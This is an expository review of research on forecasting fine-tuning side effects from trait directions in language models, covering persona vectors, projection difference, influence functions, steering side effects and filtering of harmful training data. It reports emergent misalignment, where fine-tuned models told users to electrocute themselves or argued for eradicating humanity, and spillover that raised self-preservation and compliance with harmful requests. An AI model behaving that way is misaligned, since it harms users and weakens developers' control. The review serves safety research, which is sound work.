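# Predicting which dispositions shift together under fine-tuning from representation geometry

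## Fine-tuning side effects and trait directions

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to teach a model a speciality or a manner, and they expect its other behaviour to stay roughly the same, but that behaviour often changes too. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, only on code with security holes, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these answers, including telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash, and arguing for the eradication of humanity. Betley's group found the effect by accident, as *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) notes, and called it emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears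 after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Other teams have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even data whose individual examples look harmless.

A single overall rate can hide differences in specific behaviours. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight behaviours in each, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, whereas most earlier work had reported only an overall rate. They compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the field's eight standard questions. The median gap on whichever behaviour differed most was 0.28, on a scale where 1 is the worst attainable rate. Resampling the test questions for a single model gives a gap of 0.07. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so random variation between training runs may account for some of the difference.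 Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code, the dataset that started this line of research, produced a score of zero on the standard questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. The same data can also affect models very differently, with average shifts ranging from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B.

Harmless training also has side effects. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained models towards one trait at a time and scored them on 24 traits. A trait, or disposition, is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many prompts, such as sycophancy or refusal. Teaching a model to claim sentience raised its self-preservation, and teaching it cooperation made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, in all three models they tested. They use *spillover* for the change in one trait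 caused by training towards another, and *drift* for the change that fine-tuning causes regardless of which trait it targets.

Developers would like to know before fine-tuning a model which behaviours will change and which will change together. The hope is that traits correspond to directions in the model's internal space, and that the arrangement of those directions can be used to predict both.

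### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper on which part of such a system could count as a mind, describes how the model processes them. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of blocks, or layers. In each block, an attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron combines and enriches the information in the vector. Each block adds its result to the vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last block, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

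An activation is the vector at one layer and one token. It typically holds 3,584 or 4,096 numbers in the models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that dominate this research. Qwen2.5-7B, a widely used one, has 28 blocks. The individual numbers need not mean anything. The working assumption is that meaningful properties correspond to directions in the space, so an activation far along a direction has a lot of that property.

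### Building a trait direction

The standard method contrasts two sets of answers. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) describe it for a trait they label "evil". They ask the model each question twice, with a different system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) each time. One prompt tells the model to be an evil assistant and includes one of five more detailed instructions. The other tells it to be a helpful assistant. A second language model, the judge, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. They keep a pair only if the answer from the evil prompt scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50.

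For each kept answer they average the activations over the tokens of the answer, leaving out the prompt, and do this separately at every layer. They then average over all the evil answers, average over all the others, and subtract:

$$v_\ell = \bar h^{+}_\ell - \bar h^{-}_\ell$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $\bar h^{+}_\ell$ is the mean activation on answers that show the trait, and $\bar h^{-}_\ell$ is the mean activation on the contrasting answers. The result $v_\ell$ is the trait direction, known in much of the literature as a persona vector.

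The subtraction is meant to cancel what the two sets share, such as topics, language and chat format. The remaining difference contains the trait plus anything else that separates the sets, which may include tone or length. Without the filter, a model that ignores the evil instruction and answers politely would put polite answers in the evil set. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), the difference of means needs this filtering to recover a meaningful direction.

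Recipes for computing trait directions differ in ways that are easy to overlook. Some contrast the trait prompt with an opposite prompt and others with a neutral one. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, read the activation at the last input token, without generating answers. They use five prompts for the trait and five against it, each paired with 30 questions. The "sycophancy directions" reported in two papers may therefore be somewhat different vectors.

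A direction can help forecast the effects of fine-tuning only if it exists before the fine-tuning begins, and there is good evidence that such directions do. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions from checkpoints saved during the original training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of that training, and early ones still worked on the finished assistant.

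### Projection, cosine similarity and steering

The projection of an activation $h$ onto a trait direction $v$ measures how far $h$ extends along $v$. It equals the dot product of the two vectors divided by the length of $v$, or $\langle h, v\rangle / \lVert v\rVert$. For example, the activation (3, 4) has a projection of 3 onto the direction (1, 0).

Cosine similarity compares two directions and ignores their lengths:

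$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\langle a,b\rangle}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Trait directions are rarely at right angles. Among the seven that Nghiem and colleagues extracted, the desirable traits had positive cosines with each other, as did the undesirable ones. Cosines between the two groups ranged from −0.20 to −0.45.

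Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's activations while it runs: $h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \epsilon v_\ell$, where $\epsilon$ sets the strength. If the output then shows more of the trait, the direction has a causal effect on the model's behavior and isn't just correlated with the prompts.

Together, these three points make a straightforward case for forecasting from geometry. If two directions have a cosine of 0.6, moving an activation 2 units along one raises its projection on the other by 1.2. Pushing on one trait should therefore also shift traits with similar directions. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a small test of this, using directions for nervousness and carelessness that had a correlation of 0.60. Steering with the nervousness direction alone raised carelessness, but only by 18% of the effect on nervousness. Judged behaviour and projection are on different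 scales, so the two figures need not match. Still, the geometry gave the right sign but would have been a poor guide to the size. Low similarity can also mislead. The earliest directions in the OLMo study had a cosine of only about 0.3 with their final versions, yet they still steered the finished model.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and steering does not, so applying findings about steering to fine-tuning requires separate evidence. Most of the fine-tuning in this literature uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix, trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and adds their scaled product to the original, so $\Delta W = (\alpha/r)\,BA$. The rank $r$ is the narrow dimension of the thin matrices, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant. For a matrix of 3,584 by 3,584, rank 64 means training about 459,000 numbers instead of 12.8 million, and it confines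 the change in that matrix's output to at most 64 directions. Emergent misalignment can arise at a much lower rank, as Domingues and colleagues cite work that produced it with a single rank-one adapter. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites earlier findings that separately fine-tuned models acquire similar misalignment directions, and that intervening along those directions changes the models' behavior.

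Differences of means and steering were both in use by 2023. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues combined them in *Persona Vectors* (July 2025), and later papers credit them with most of the toolkit. They used trait directions to track, predict and prevent shifts in a model's character during fine-tuning. To predict shifts, they scored training examples by projection difference, which compares a training answer with the model's own answer to the same prompt. To prevent them, they introduced preventative steering, which adds the unwanted direction during training and removes it afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* faults accounts of this kind for resting on "complicated, subjectively defined manipulations" of internal representations. The charge of subjectivity has some merit, because a direction depends heavily on someone's choice of prompts and judge.

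### What a forecast ranks, and when

"Predicting the effects of fine-tuning" can mean at least three tasks, and success at one of them says little about the others.

One task is to rank datasets, predicting which candidates will raise a given trait in a given model. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of this type in *Alignment Forecasting*, with over 5,000 questions that each combine one of 17 models, one of 32 datasets and one of 16 failure modes.

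Another use is to rank the examples in a dataset so that someone can remove the worst. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) do this in *Concept Influence* and check the ranking by retraining either without the top-scoring examples or on them alone.

The last is to rank how much traits B, C and D will move after training that targets trait A, which Hunter and colleagues measure. Of the three, this is the hardest to do well without understanding the data's specific effects, because a dataset can be correctly marked as dangerous without anyone knowing what kind of danger it brings. The benchmark of Domingues and colleagues shows how much a single score can miss. A model's score on the eight standard questions correlated at 0.84 with its average shift over eight behaviours, but left 40.5% of the variation in the behaviour profiles unexplained. Traits also differ in how far they spread across subject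 matter. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) counts a persona as generalising when training on prompts from one domain makes it appear in answers to prompts from another.

When a quantity can be measured matters just as much. Projections of the training data need only the original model, so, as Kowal and colleagues point out, practitioners can use them to anticipate the effects of data without fine-tuning on it. Other quantities are available only once training has begun. Nghiem and colleagues paused their runs every ten steps, projected the model's activations on seven trait directions and used the results to estimate how misaligned the model had become. The estimates separated dangerous checkpoints from safe ones almost perfectly, and in 20 of 24 dangerous runs the alarm came no later than the bad behaviour. This method can detect misalignment during a run, but it can't predict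 it before training starts. Shifts measured by comparing a model before and after training are available only afterwards, so they can only help to explain what happened.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activations on test prompts before fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answers to each prompt would be afterwards. They explained 20 to 50% of the variation. But they fitted their regression to the scores of models they had already fine-tuned, so their predictions relied only partly on information available before fine-tuning.

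### What a forecast has to beat

A correlation between geometry and behaviour means little until one knows what a cruder method would have scored.

The simplest control is a random direction. It can have some predictive power because fine-tuning does not move activations at random, even though two random directions in 3,584 dimensions have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. In the models of Nghiem and colleagues, five components accounted for at least 96.9% of the variation in how activations shifted during training. When nearly all the movement is along a few directions, almost any other direction overlaps with them a little, so its projection tracks how much the model has changed overall. A direction for an unrelated trait is a stricter control. Grant and colleagues use both, with a random vector and a sycophancy vector scaled to the same length as the evil vector.

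Drift is a more serious competitor. Hunter and colleagues trained copies of their models on datasets meant to teach nothing in particular, and traits still shifted. They then predicted the spillover from training on trait A to trait B without using any information about A, by averaging the effects on B of training on all the other traits. This prediction reached a rank correlation of 0.58 with the measured spillover (1 would be a perfect ordering, 0 no relation). A geometric method with a seemingly respectable score of 0.5 on the same test would do worse than a method that ignores which trait the training targets. However, averaging requires a set of earlier fine-tunes of the same model, which a projection does not.

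Drift also distorts the geometry. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues measured how 24 fine-tunes, each aimed at a different trait, had shifted a model's activations on neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosines, even for traits that behave as opposites, and one common axis accounted for about half the length of each shift. A high similarity between two such shifts may mean only that both models were fine-tuned. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen and colleagues guard against the same problem by saying a failure mode has emerged only if it rises by more than the model's drift under benign fine-tuning.

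The remaining alternative is to have a language model predict the outcome from the data or a description of the experiment. This needs no access to activations, so it also works on proprietary models. With a plain prompt, the predictions are poor. Across 17 leading models, Chen and colleagues found AUROC scores between 0.48 and 0.65. AUROC is the probability of ranking a real case above a false one, and random guessing scores 0.5. A more structured approach does much better. An AI auditor searched the dataset and rated how strongly and broadly it pushed towards misbehaviour, and a simple regression combining these ratings with base rates reached 0.801. When Claude Opus 5.5 predicted spillover between traits from the test definitions alone, its rank correlation was about 0.35, well below drift's.

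## Why a projection could forecast a behavioural change

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, while a projection describes its activations, so forecasting from projections needs an argument that connects the two. Kowal and colleagues make this connection by starting from a standard estimate of how one training example affects a trained model and simplifying it until only a projection is left. Each simplification makes the score easier to compute but leaves out part of the original estimate.

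### From influence functions to projection difference

The starting point is the influence function, which Frank Hampel introduced in robust statistics in 1974. Suppose training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples, where the loss $L$ measures how poorly the model predicts the training text. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\delta$. The best weights become

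$$\hat\theta_{\delta} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta) + \delta L(z,\theta)$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\delta$ shows how fast the weights move:

$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta_\delta}{d\delta}\right|_{\delta=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction of weight space. For any quantity $\phi$ that depends on the weights, the chain rule then gives the influence of $z$ on $\phi$:

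$$I_\phi(z) = -\nabla_\theta\phi(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A positive value means that more weight on $z$ would raise $\phi$. Kowal and colleagues drop the minus sign after this equation, but it is needed because without it an example that strengthens a trait would later get a negative score. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that the sign flips if the formula estimates the effect of leaving an example out instead of giving it more weight.

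Even this formula is an approximation for a language model. Its derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, with a single lowest point, but neural networks don't have convex losses. It also assumes an infinitesimal $\delta$, but removing an example means setting $\delta = -1/n$, which is finite.

**Replacing the answer with a trait direction.** Researchers usually take $\phi$ to be the loss on one test answer. The trouble is that this tends to pick out training examples that share the answer's incidental content. Kowal and colleagues give the case of a model that answered a question about revenge with violent advice, and mentioned identity checks and speech laws along the way. Standard influence functions traced the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. So they replaced the loss with the activation along a trait direction $v$ at layer $\ell$, on a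 test input $x'$:

$$f_v(x') = \langle v, a_\ell(x';\theta)\rangle, \qquad I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Kowal and colleagues call this Concept Influence. It uses one internal number in place of the behaviour, so it ignores everything that happens after layer $\ell$. That number can rise without changing the answer, and fine-tuning can also change the answer by a route that doesn't involve $v$. They computed Concept Influence on test answers sampled from the fine-tuned model, so in this full form it explains a result rather than forecasting it.

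**Setting the Hessian to the identity.** With $H = I$ the score becomes a plain dot product of two gradients:

$$I_v(z) \approx -\nabla_\theta f_v(x')^\top\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

This discards curvature. In the full formula, the weights move little in directions where a change would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data, whereas with the identity they move equally easily in every direction. This reduces accuracy, at least on a small scale. Hong (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, found in a controlled classification task that closer approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores. But inverting the true Hessian of a large language model is infeasible, so in practice one must choose between cruder and finer substitutes. The finest may not be worth the extra effort. *Under the Influence* uses K-FAC without its usual eigenvalue correction, as the correction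 did not clearly improve the results.

The simplification also helps with forecasting. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla_\theta L(z)$, and so changes $f_v$ by about $-\eta\,\nabla_\theta f_v^\top\nabla_\theta L(z)$, which is the simplified formula up to a constant. The formula therefore applies to the original model just before its first training step, not only to a model that has finished training.

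**Setting the Jacobian product to the identity.** Let $J_z$ be the Jacobian of the activation on example $z$, a matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each number in the activation. Let $g_z$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. By the chain rule, $\nabla_\theta L(z) = J_z^\top g_z$ and $\nabla_\theta f_v(x') = J_{x'}^\top v$, so

$$I_v(z) \approx -v^\top J_{x'}J_z^\top g_z = -v^\top M g_z, \qquad M = J_{x'}J_z^\top$$

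$M$ describes how a push on the activations of the training example, once it has turned into a change of weights, moves the activations on the test input. Kowal and colleagues set $M = I$ to avoid computing Jacobians, which leaves

$$I_v(z) \approx \langle v, -g_z\rangle$$

The vector $-g_z$ is the direction in which a small change in the activation would reduce the loss fastest. The score is therefore high when moving the activation towards the trait would make the training answer more likely.

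This assumption probably limits the forecast more than any other in the chain, because it removes the test input $x'$. It implies that whatever an example teaches carries over in full to every other prompt, whether about medicine, code or cooking. But much of forecasting the effects of fine-tuning is predicting how far a lesson carries over.

The assumption fails even when the training text and the test text are the same. Grant and colleagues work out how one training step changes the activation $h_t$ at token $t$:

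$$\Delta h_t \approx -\eta J_tJ_t^\top \nabla_{h_t}L \;-\; \eta\sum_{t'\neq t} J_tJ_{t'}^\top\nabla_{h_{t'}}L$$

An activation moves exactly along its negative gradient only if $J_tJ_t^\top$ is proportional to the identity and the contributions of all other tokens vanish. Those contributions don't vanish in a transformer, because all tokens share the same weights. Grant and colleagues took single training steps on 100 "evil" sequences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared the actual change in activations with the negative gradient. The two had a positive cosine similarity but were not equivalent. The actual change had a positive cosine similarity with the evil direction only in the later layers. The gradient therefore partly predicts how activations will change, and how well it does so depends on the layer.

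**Replacing the gradient with a difference of activations.** Write the training example as a prompt $x$ with answer $y$, and let $y'$ be the model's own answer to the same prompt. Kowal and colleagues argue that a large gradient goes with a large gap between the activations on $y$ and on $y'$, and substitute the gap for the gradient:

$$\mathrm{PD}(z) = \langle v,\; a_\ell(x,y) - a_\ell(x,y')\rangle$$

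This is projection difference, the score from *Persona Vectors*. Unlike the earlier steps, the substitution doesn't follow from algebra, and Kowal and colleagues give it only as an approximate proportionality. It is sensible at one extreme, because if the model already gives the training answer, the gap is close to zero and the model has almost nothing to learn. Otherwise the gap includes every difference between the two texts, even those the model doesn't need to learn. The substitution also relies on a reasonable guess that training will move the model's activations when it *writes* its own answer toward its activations when it *reads* the training answer.

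**Dropping the model's own answer.** The vector filter goes one step further:

$$\mathrm{VF}(z) = \langle v,\; a_\ell(x,y)\rangle$$

The vector filter ignores the baseline, which is the projection of the model's own answer. Suppose a training answer projects at 6 on the sycophancy direction and the model's own answer at 5, while for another prompt the two figures are 4 and 0. The vector filter ranks the first training answer higher. Projection difference subtracts the baseline, giving scores of 1 and 4, so it ranks the second higher. The model already flatters the user in the first case and has little left to learn. Kowal and colleagues raise the same concern about their filter.

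Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with projection difference and 57 with the vector filter, which doesn't generate answers. In retraining tests, the two faster scores often did about as well as standard influence functions. In nearly every comparison, their rankings were closer to those of Concept Influence than to those of standard influence functions. This suggests that choosing a trait direction as the target affects which examples rank highest more than the later approximations do.

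### One displacement, many traits

Projection difference is linear, and this makes it useful for more than one trait at a time. Averaged over a dataset of $N$ examples, it equals $\langle v, d\rangle$, where

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a_\ell(x_i,y_i) - a_\ell(x_i,y_i')\big]$$

The vector $d$ is the dataset's displacement. It does not depend on $v$, so one can compute it once and project it onto any number of trait directions, using one dot product to forecast each trait.

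There is some direct evidence that fine-tuning can act like a displacement. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) examines how a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" by training on its output, even when that output is only sequences of numbers. Fine-tuning installed a single direction in the student's residual stream, closely aligned with the teacher's steering vector for the trait. The alignment grew steadily over the first 1,000 training steps, but stayed at about 0.1 when the student trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt. Number sequences are an unusually clean case, though, and a dataset of real conversations may shift a model in ways that one vector describes poorly.

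An example in two dimensions shows what a displacement adds to the similarity of two traits. Take the trait directions $u = (1, 0)$ and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. A displacement $d$ has a part along $u$ and a part $d_\perp$ at right angles to it, so its score on $w$ splits in two:

$$\langle w,d\rangle = \cos(u,w)\,\langle u,d\rangle + \langle w,d_\perp\rangle$$

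All four datasets below score 2 on $u$.

| Displacement | Score on $u$ | Score on $w$ | Part from the cosine | Part from $d_\perp$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| (2, −1.5) | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| (2, −3) | 2 | −1.2 | 1.2 | −2.4 |

With the displacement (2, 1), the two traits rise by the same amount. With (2, −1.5), $u$ rises and $w$ doesn't change, and with (2, −3), $u$ rises and $w$ falls. Only the dataset differs between these cases, since the traits and their similarity stay the same. The raw cosine gives the right answer only for (2, 0), where the data move activations exactly along $u$.

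Steering moves activations only along the chosen direction at the layer where it acts. Training data can differ from the model's own answers in several ways at once. A set of sycophantic answers may also be shorter, warmer and less technical, and each of those differences adds to $d$.

Across many datasets, the cosine would still be a good guide on average if displacements pointed in all directions equally often. Suppose the displacements have mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The scores on $u$ and $w$ then have covariance $u^\top\Sigma w$. If $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity, the correlation between the two scores equals $\cos(u,w)$. If instead every displacement lies along one line, any two traits with nonzero scores are perfectly correlated or perfectly anticorrelated, whatever their cosine. Real fine-tuning looks closer to the second case, since a few components accounted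 for nearly all the movement in the runs of Nghiem and colleagues.

### Symmetry and opposites

Anyone who forecasts spillover from raw cosines makes two predictions that experiments can check.

Forecasting spillover from cosines involves two assumptions. The first is that spillover is equal in both directions. Since $\cos(u,w) = \cos(w,u)$, training on A should move B as much as training on B moves A, if the two fine-tunes push equally hard on their own traits. The second is that training on opposite traits has opposite effects. Since $\cos(-u,w) = -\cos(u,w)$, training a model to be blunt should shift every other trait as much as training it to be sycophantic does, but in the opposite direction. This assumption seems natural because of how researchers build trait directions, where swapping the two sets of answers turns $v$ into $-v$ exactly. But that doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning on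 opposite traits will produce opposite changes in behaviour.

Neither prediction follows from a forecast based on displacements. Suppose the data for $u$ displace activations by (2, 1) and the data for $w$ displace them by (0, 2.5). Each dataset scores 2 on its own trait. Training on $u$ should raise $w$ by 2, while training on $w$ should leave $u$ unchanged. This asymmetry would rule out the raw cosine as an explanation, but projections could still forecast behaviour. In practice, Hunter and colleagues found that the reverse effect predicts spillover from supervised fine-tuning with a rank correlation of only 0.18.

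Drift can also make the displacements from opposite fine-tunes point in similar directions. Suppose every fine-tune shares a drift of (0, 3), and training towards $u$ or away from it adds (2, 0) or (−2, 0). The total displacements are then (2, 3) and (−2, 3). Their scores on $u$ are 2 and −2, as expected, but their cosine is positive, at about 0.38. Their scores on $w$ are 3.6 and 1.2, so both datasets raise it. Shared drift may be why the activation shifts that Hunter and colleagues compared all had positive cosines. Subtracting the drift before comparing displacements would recover the expected pattern in the toy example, where the drift is known and identical in every run.

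### Writing at one layer and reading at another

So far a single direction has served both to push a trait and to detect it, but these are separate functions inside a model. A vector added at layer 13 passes through several more blocks before the model produces a word. These blocks amplify some of its components, shrink others, and add components in new directions, so the change may point in a different direction by the time later layers respond to it.

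Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested whether allowing for this improves forecasts. To measure the effects of steering, they first built a difference-of-means direction for each of 67 behaviours, from asking clarifying questions to refusing borderline requests, in three models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B). About 50 directions per model reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. They steered with each of these at five strengths on 96 prompts, and a judge model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours. This took about 128,000 answers per model.

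Steering had a statistically significant side effect in 33 to 50% of the tested pairs, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while random directions moved scores by about 0.007. Among pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No symmetric measure of similarity can predict the sign of both effects in such a pair. Raw cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in effects on behaviours held out from the fit, and only about 1% in Gemma-3-12B.

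Their alternative uses two ingredients, both learned from ordinary, unsteered answers. A linear probe $r_j$ detects behaviour $j$ from activations at a later layer, four or five blocks after the steering. A matrix $W$, the propagation map, predicts the activation at that later layer from the activation at the steered one. The forecast for the effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is

$$\hat M_{ij} = \langle Wv_i,\; r_j\rangle$$

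This is still a projection, but it projects a transported vector onto a direction fitted for reading. It can also be asymmetric. For example, let two steering directions be at right angles, $v_A = (1,0)$ and $v_B = (0,1)$, with probes identical to them. If $W$ maps $v_A$ to (1, 0.5) and $v_B$ to (−0.3, 1), then steering A raises B by 0.5 and steering B lowers A by 0.3, although the raw cosine between the two directions is 0. $W$ resembles the matrix $M$ that Kowal and colleagues set to the identity, in that both link a push to its effect, but $W$ carries an activation from one layer to another, while $M$ carries a lesson from one text to another.

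Ong and colleagues scored each method by the rank correlation between its forecasts and the measured effects. The table gives the results for steering directions whose effects were withheld from the forecaster.

| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine of steering directions | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Steering direction on the probe, without the map | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
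| Propagation map and probe | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Actual activation shift on the probe | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.343 |
| Estimated ceiling set by measurement noise | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The map did better than raw cosine both when the researchers held out the steered behaviour and when they held out the affected one, and the margin was statistically significant in five of the six comparisons. On the Gemma models, much of the gain came from using a probe to read the target behaviour. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe alone did slightly worse than raw cosine, so the gain came from the map.

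The improvement is mostly in ranking. For the tenth of effects that it predicted to be largest, the map got the sign right in 68 to 78% of cases, against 66 to 75% for raw cosine. In a matched comparison, its advantage was 1.4 to 4.1 percentage points, which could not be distinguished from zero in any of the models. Ranking behaviours by how much they move on average, regardless of what is steered, was better than the map at finding the largest effects. It put more truly large effects among its top five picks (42 to 54%, against 25 to 34% for the map). As with drift in fine-tuning, some behaviours are easier to move than others. But calculating those averages requires the steering experiments that a forecast is supposed to replace.

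Replacing the map's prediction with the activation shift that steering actually caused barely helped, except on Gemma-3-12B, so most of the remaining error lies in the probes. When Ong and colleagues refitted the reading directions to the measured effects of other steering vectors, the rank correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. This is encouraging because it means a linear reading of the activation shift contains a good deal of information about which behaviours will change. However, directions learned from ordinary text are not the best ones for reading an artificial change, and finding better ones required measurements of this kind, which a forecaster lacks at the outset.

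All of these results concern steering, not fine-tuning. A researcher who steers a model chooses the displacement, and the later layers keep their weights. With fine-tuning, the forecaster has to estimate the displacement from the data, and training usually changes the later layers too, so a map fitted to the original model may not describe the tuned one. Replacing $v_i$ with a dataset's displacement $d$ would give a fine-tuning forecast of $\langle Wd, r_j\rangle$, but Ong and colleagues did not test this forecast.

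## Scoring training data before fine-tuning

A training example's score predicts whether fine-tuning on that example will strengthen the trait. Researchers usually check these predictions by retraining. They score every example in a dataset, remove the highest-scoring ones, fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on the rest and measure the trait again. Alternatively, they train only on the highest-scoring examples. Either result means little without a control run that removes (or keeps) the same number of examples at random, since shrinking a dataset can itself change the outcome.

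This test is easier when half the examples are plainly bad and half are fine, because a method only has to tell the two apart. Most of the early successes came from tests like this.

### Datasets that are half bad

Kowal and colleagues used four such mixtures, covering political opinions, medical advice, computer code and grade-school maths. Half the answers in each were sound, and the other half contained conspiracy theories, dangerous advice, security holes or wrong sums. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each mixture with LoRA, and a judge model scored the results from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy. They then ranked the examples by influence functions, Concept Influence, projection difference and the vector filter, and retrained the models.

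In most settings, removing the top-ranked examples weakened the trait, and training only on them strengthened it. Training on just the top 10 to 20% could produce a more evil model than training on the whole mixture. The difference was most striking for insecure code, where Qwen had an evil score of about 1 after training on the full mixture and roughly ten times that after training on a selected subset. A dataset can therefore contain a harmful subset even when it looks nearly harmless as a whole.

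The flawed maths answers were the hardest to detect. In one, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the answer concludes that she sold 96 in May. Nothing in the text is evil, so its activations are unlikely to extend far along an evil direction, which is the only thing the vector filter measures. On this dataset the filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. Projection difference did better, presumably because it subtracts the projection of the model's own answer, but it was still less reliable than the influence-based scores. This is roughly what the derivation of the projection scores suggests, since they ignore how training on one text changes the model's behaviour on others. Bad arithmetic can make a model evil only through that effect.

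No method was best in every case. Concept Influence did best for evil in Qwen on all four datasets. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference did best on the opinions and medical advice datasets. Kowal and colleagues suspect the baseline helped, because the original model was already somewhat sycophantic. On Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that use a trait direction, and the vector filter, the fastest of the four methods, worked well.

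The scores that still worked on the maths relied on answers from the fine-tuned model, so they can't be computed before fine-tuning. The projections, which need only the original model, failed on the maths.

Kowal and colleagues also tried real data from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people, of which about 2 to 3% are toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on a test of multi-turn instruction following from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest also gave an instruction-following score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8. This result is useful for preparing data, but the evil scores differ by less than two points on a 100-point scale, and the result must be partly due to how little data the model needed to learn to follow instructions.

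In a 2026 Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee ran a similar test that included a language-model judge. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats and used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read each example and scored it against a description of the behaviour. A second method used a probe, a linear classifier trained on the activations of synthetic answers that strongly showed or lacked the behaviour. A third averaged how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on prompts that bring out the behaviour, then looked for training examples with a similar shift. Another method, EK-FAC, is a standard approximation to influence functions.

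| Method of removal | Bad examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC influence | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge easily outperformed the other methods, and it needed no access to the model. The probe doesn't require a finished fine-tune either, but the activation method can't be used in advance because it compares the model before and after training. Influence scores also require a model that has already trained on the data.

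EK-FAC removed more of the bad examples than the activation method did, yet left twice as much misalignment. Either some bad examples do far more damage than others or retraining is noisy, and it's hard to tell which from a single figure per condition. The test is also easy for a judge that reads the examples. Financial advice and general chat differ in topic as well as in harm, so the judge could do quite well by removing everything about money.

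### Ranking examples that are all bad

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) removed that shortcut in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* by using datasets in which every answer is bad. Each dataset contained about 5,900 pieces of wrong or unsafe advice on a single topic (careers, cars or education). The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on each dataset and scored every example by its estimated influence on misaligned answers. They retrained the model 12 times for each filter, with different random seeds and data orderings, which is far more replication than in most studies in this area.

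After the model was trained on the career advice, about 45% of its answers to 44 test questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. So removing harmful examples can make the model more misaligned if they are the less harmful ones.

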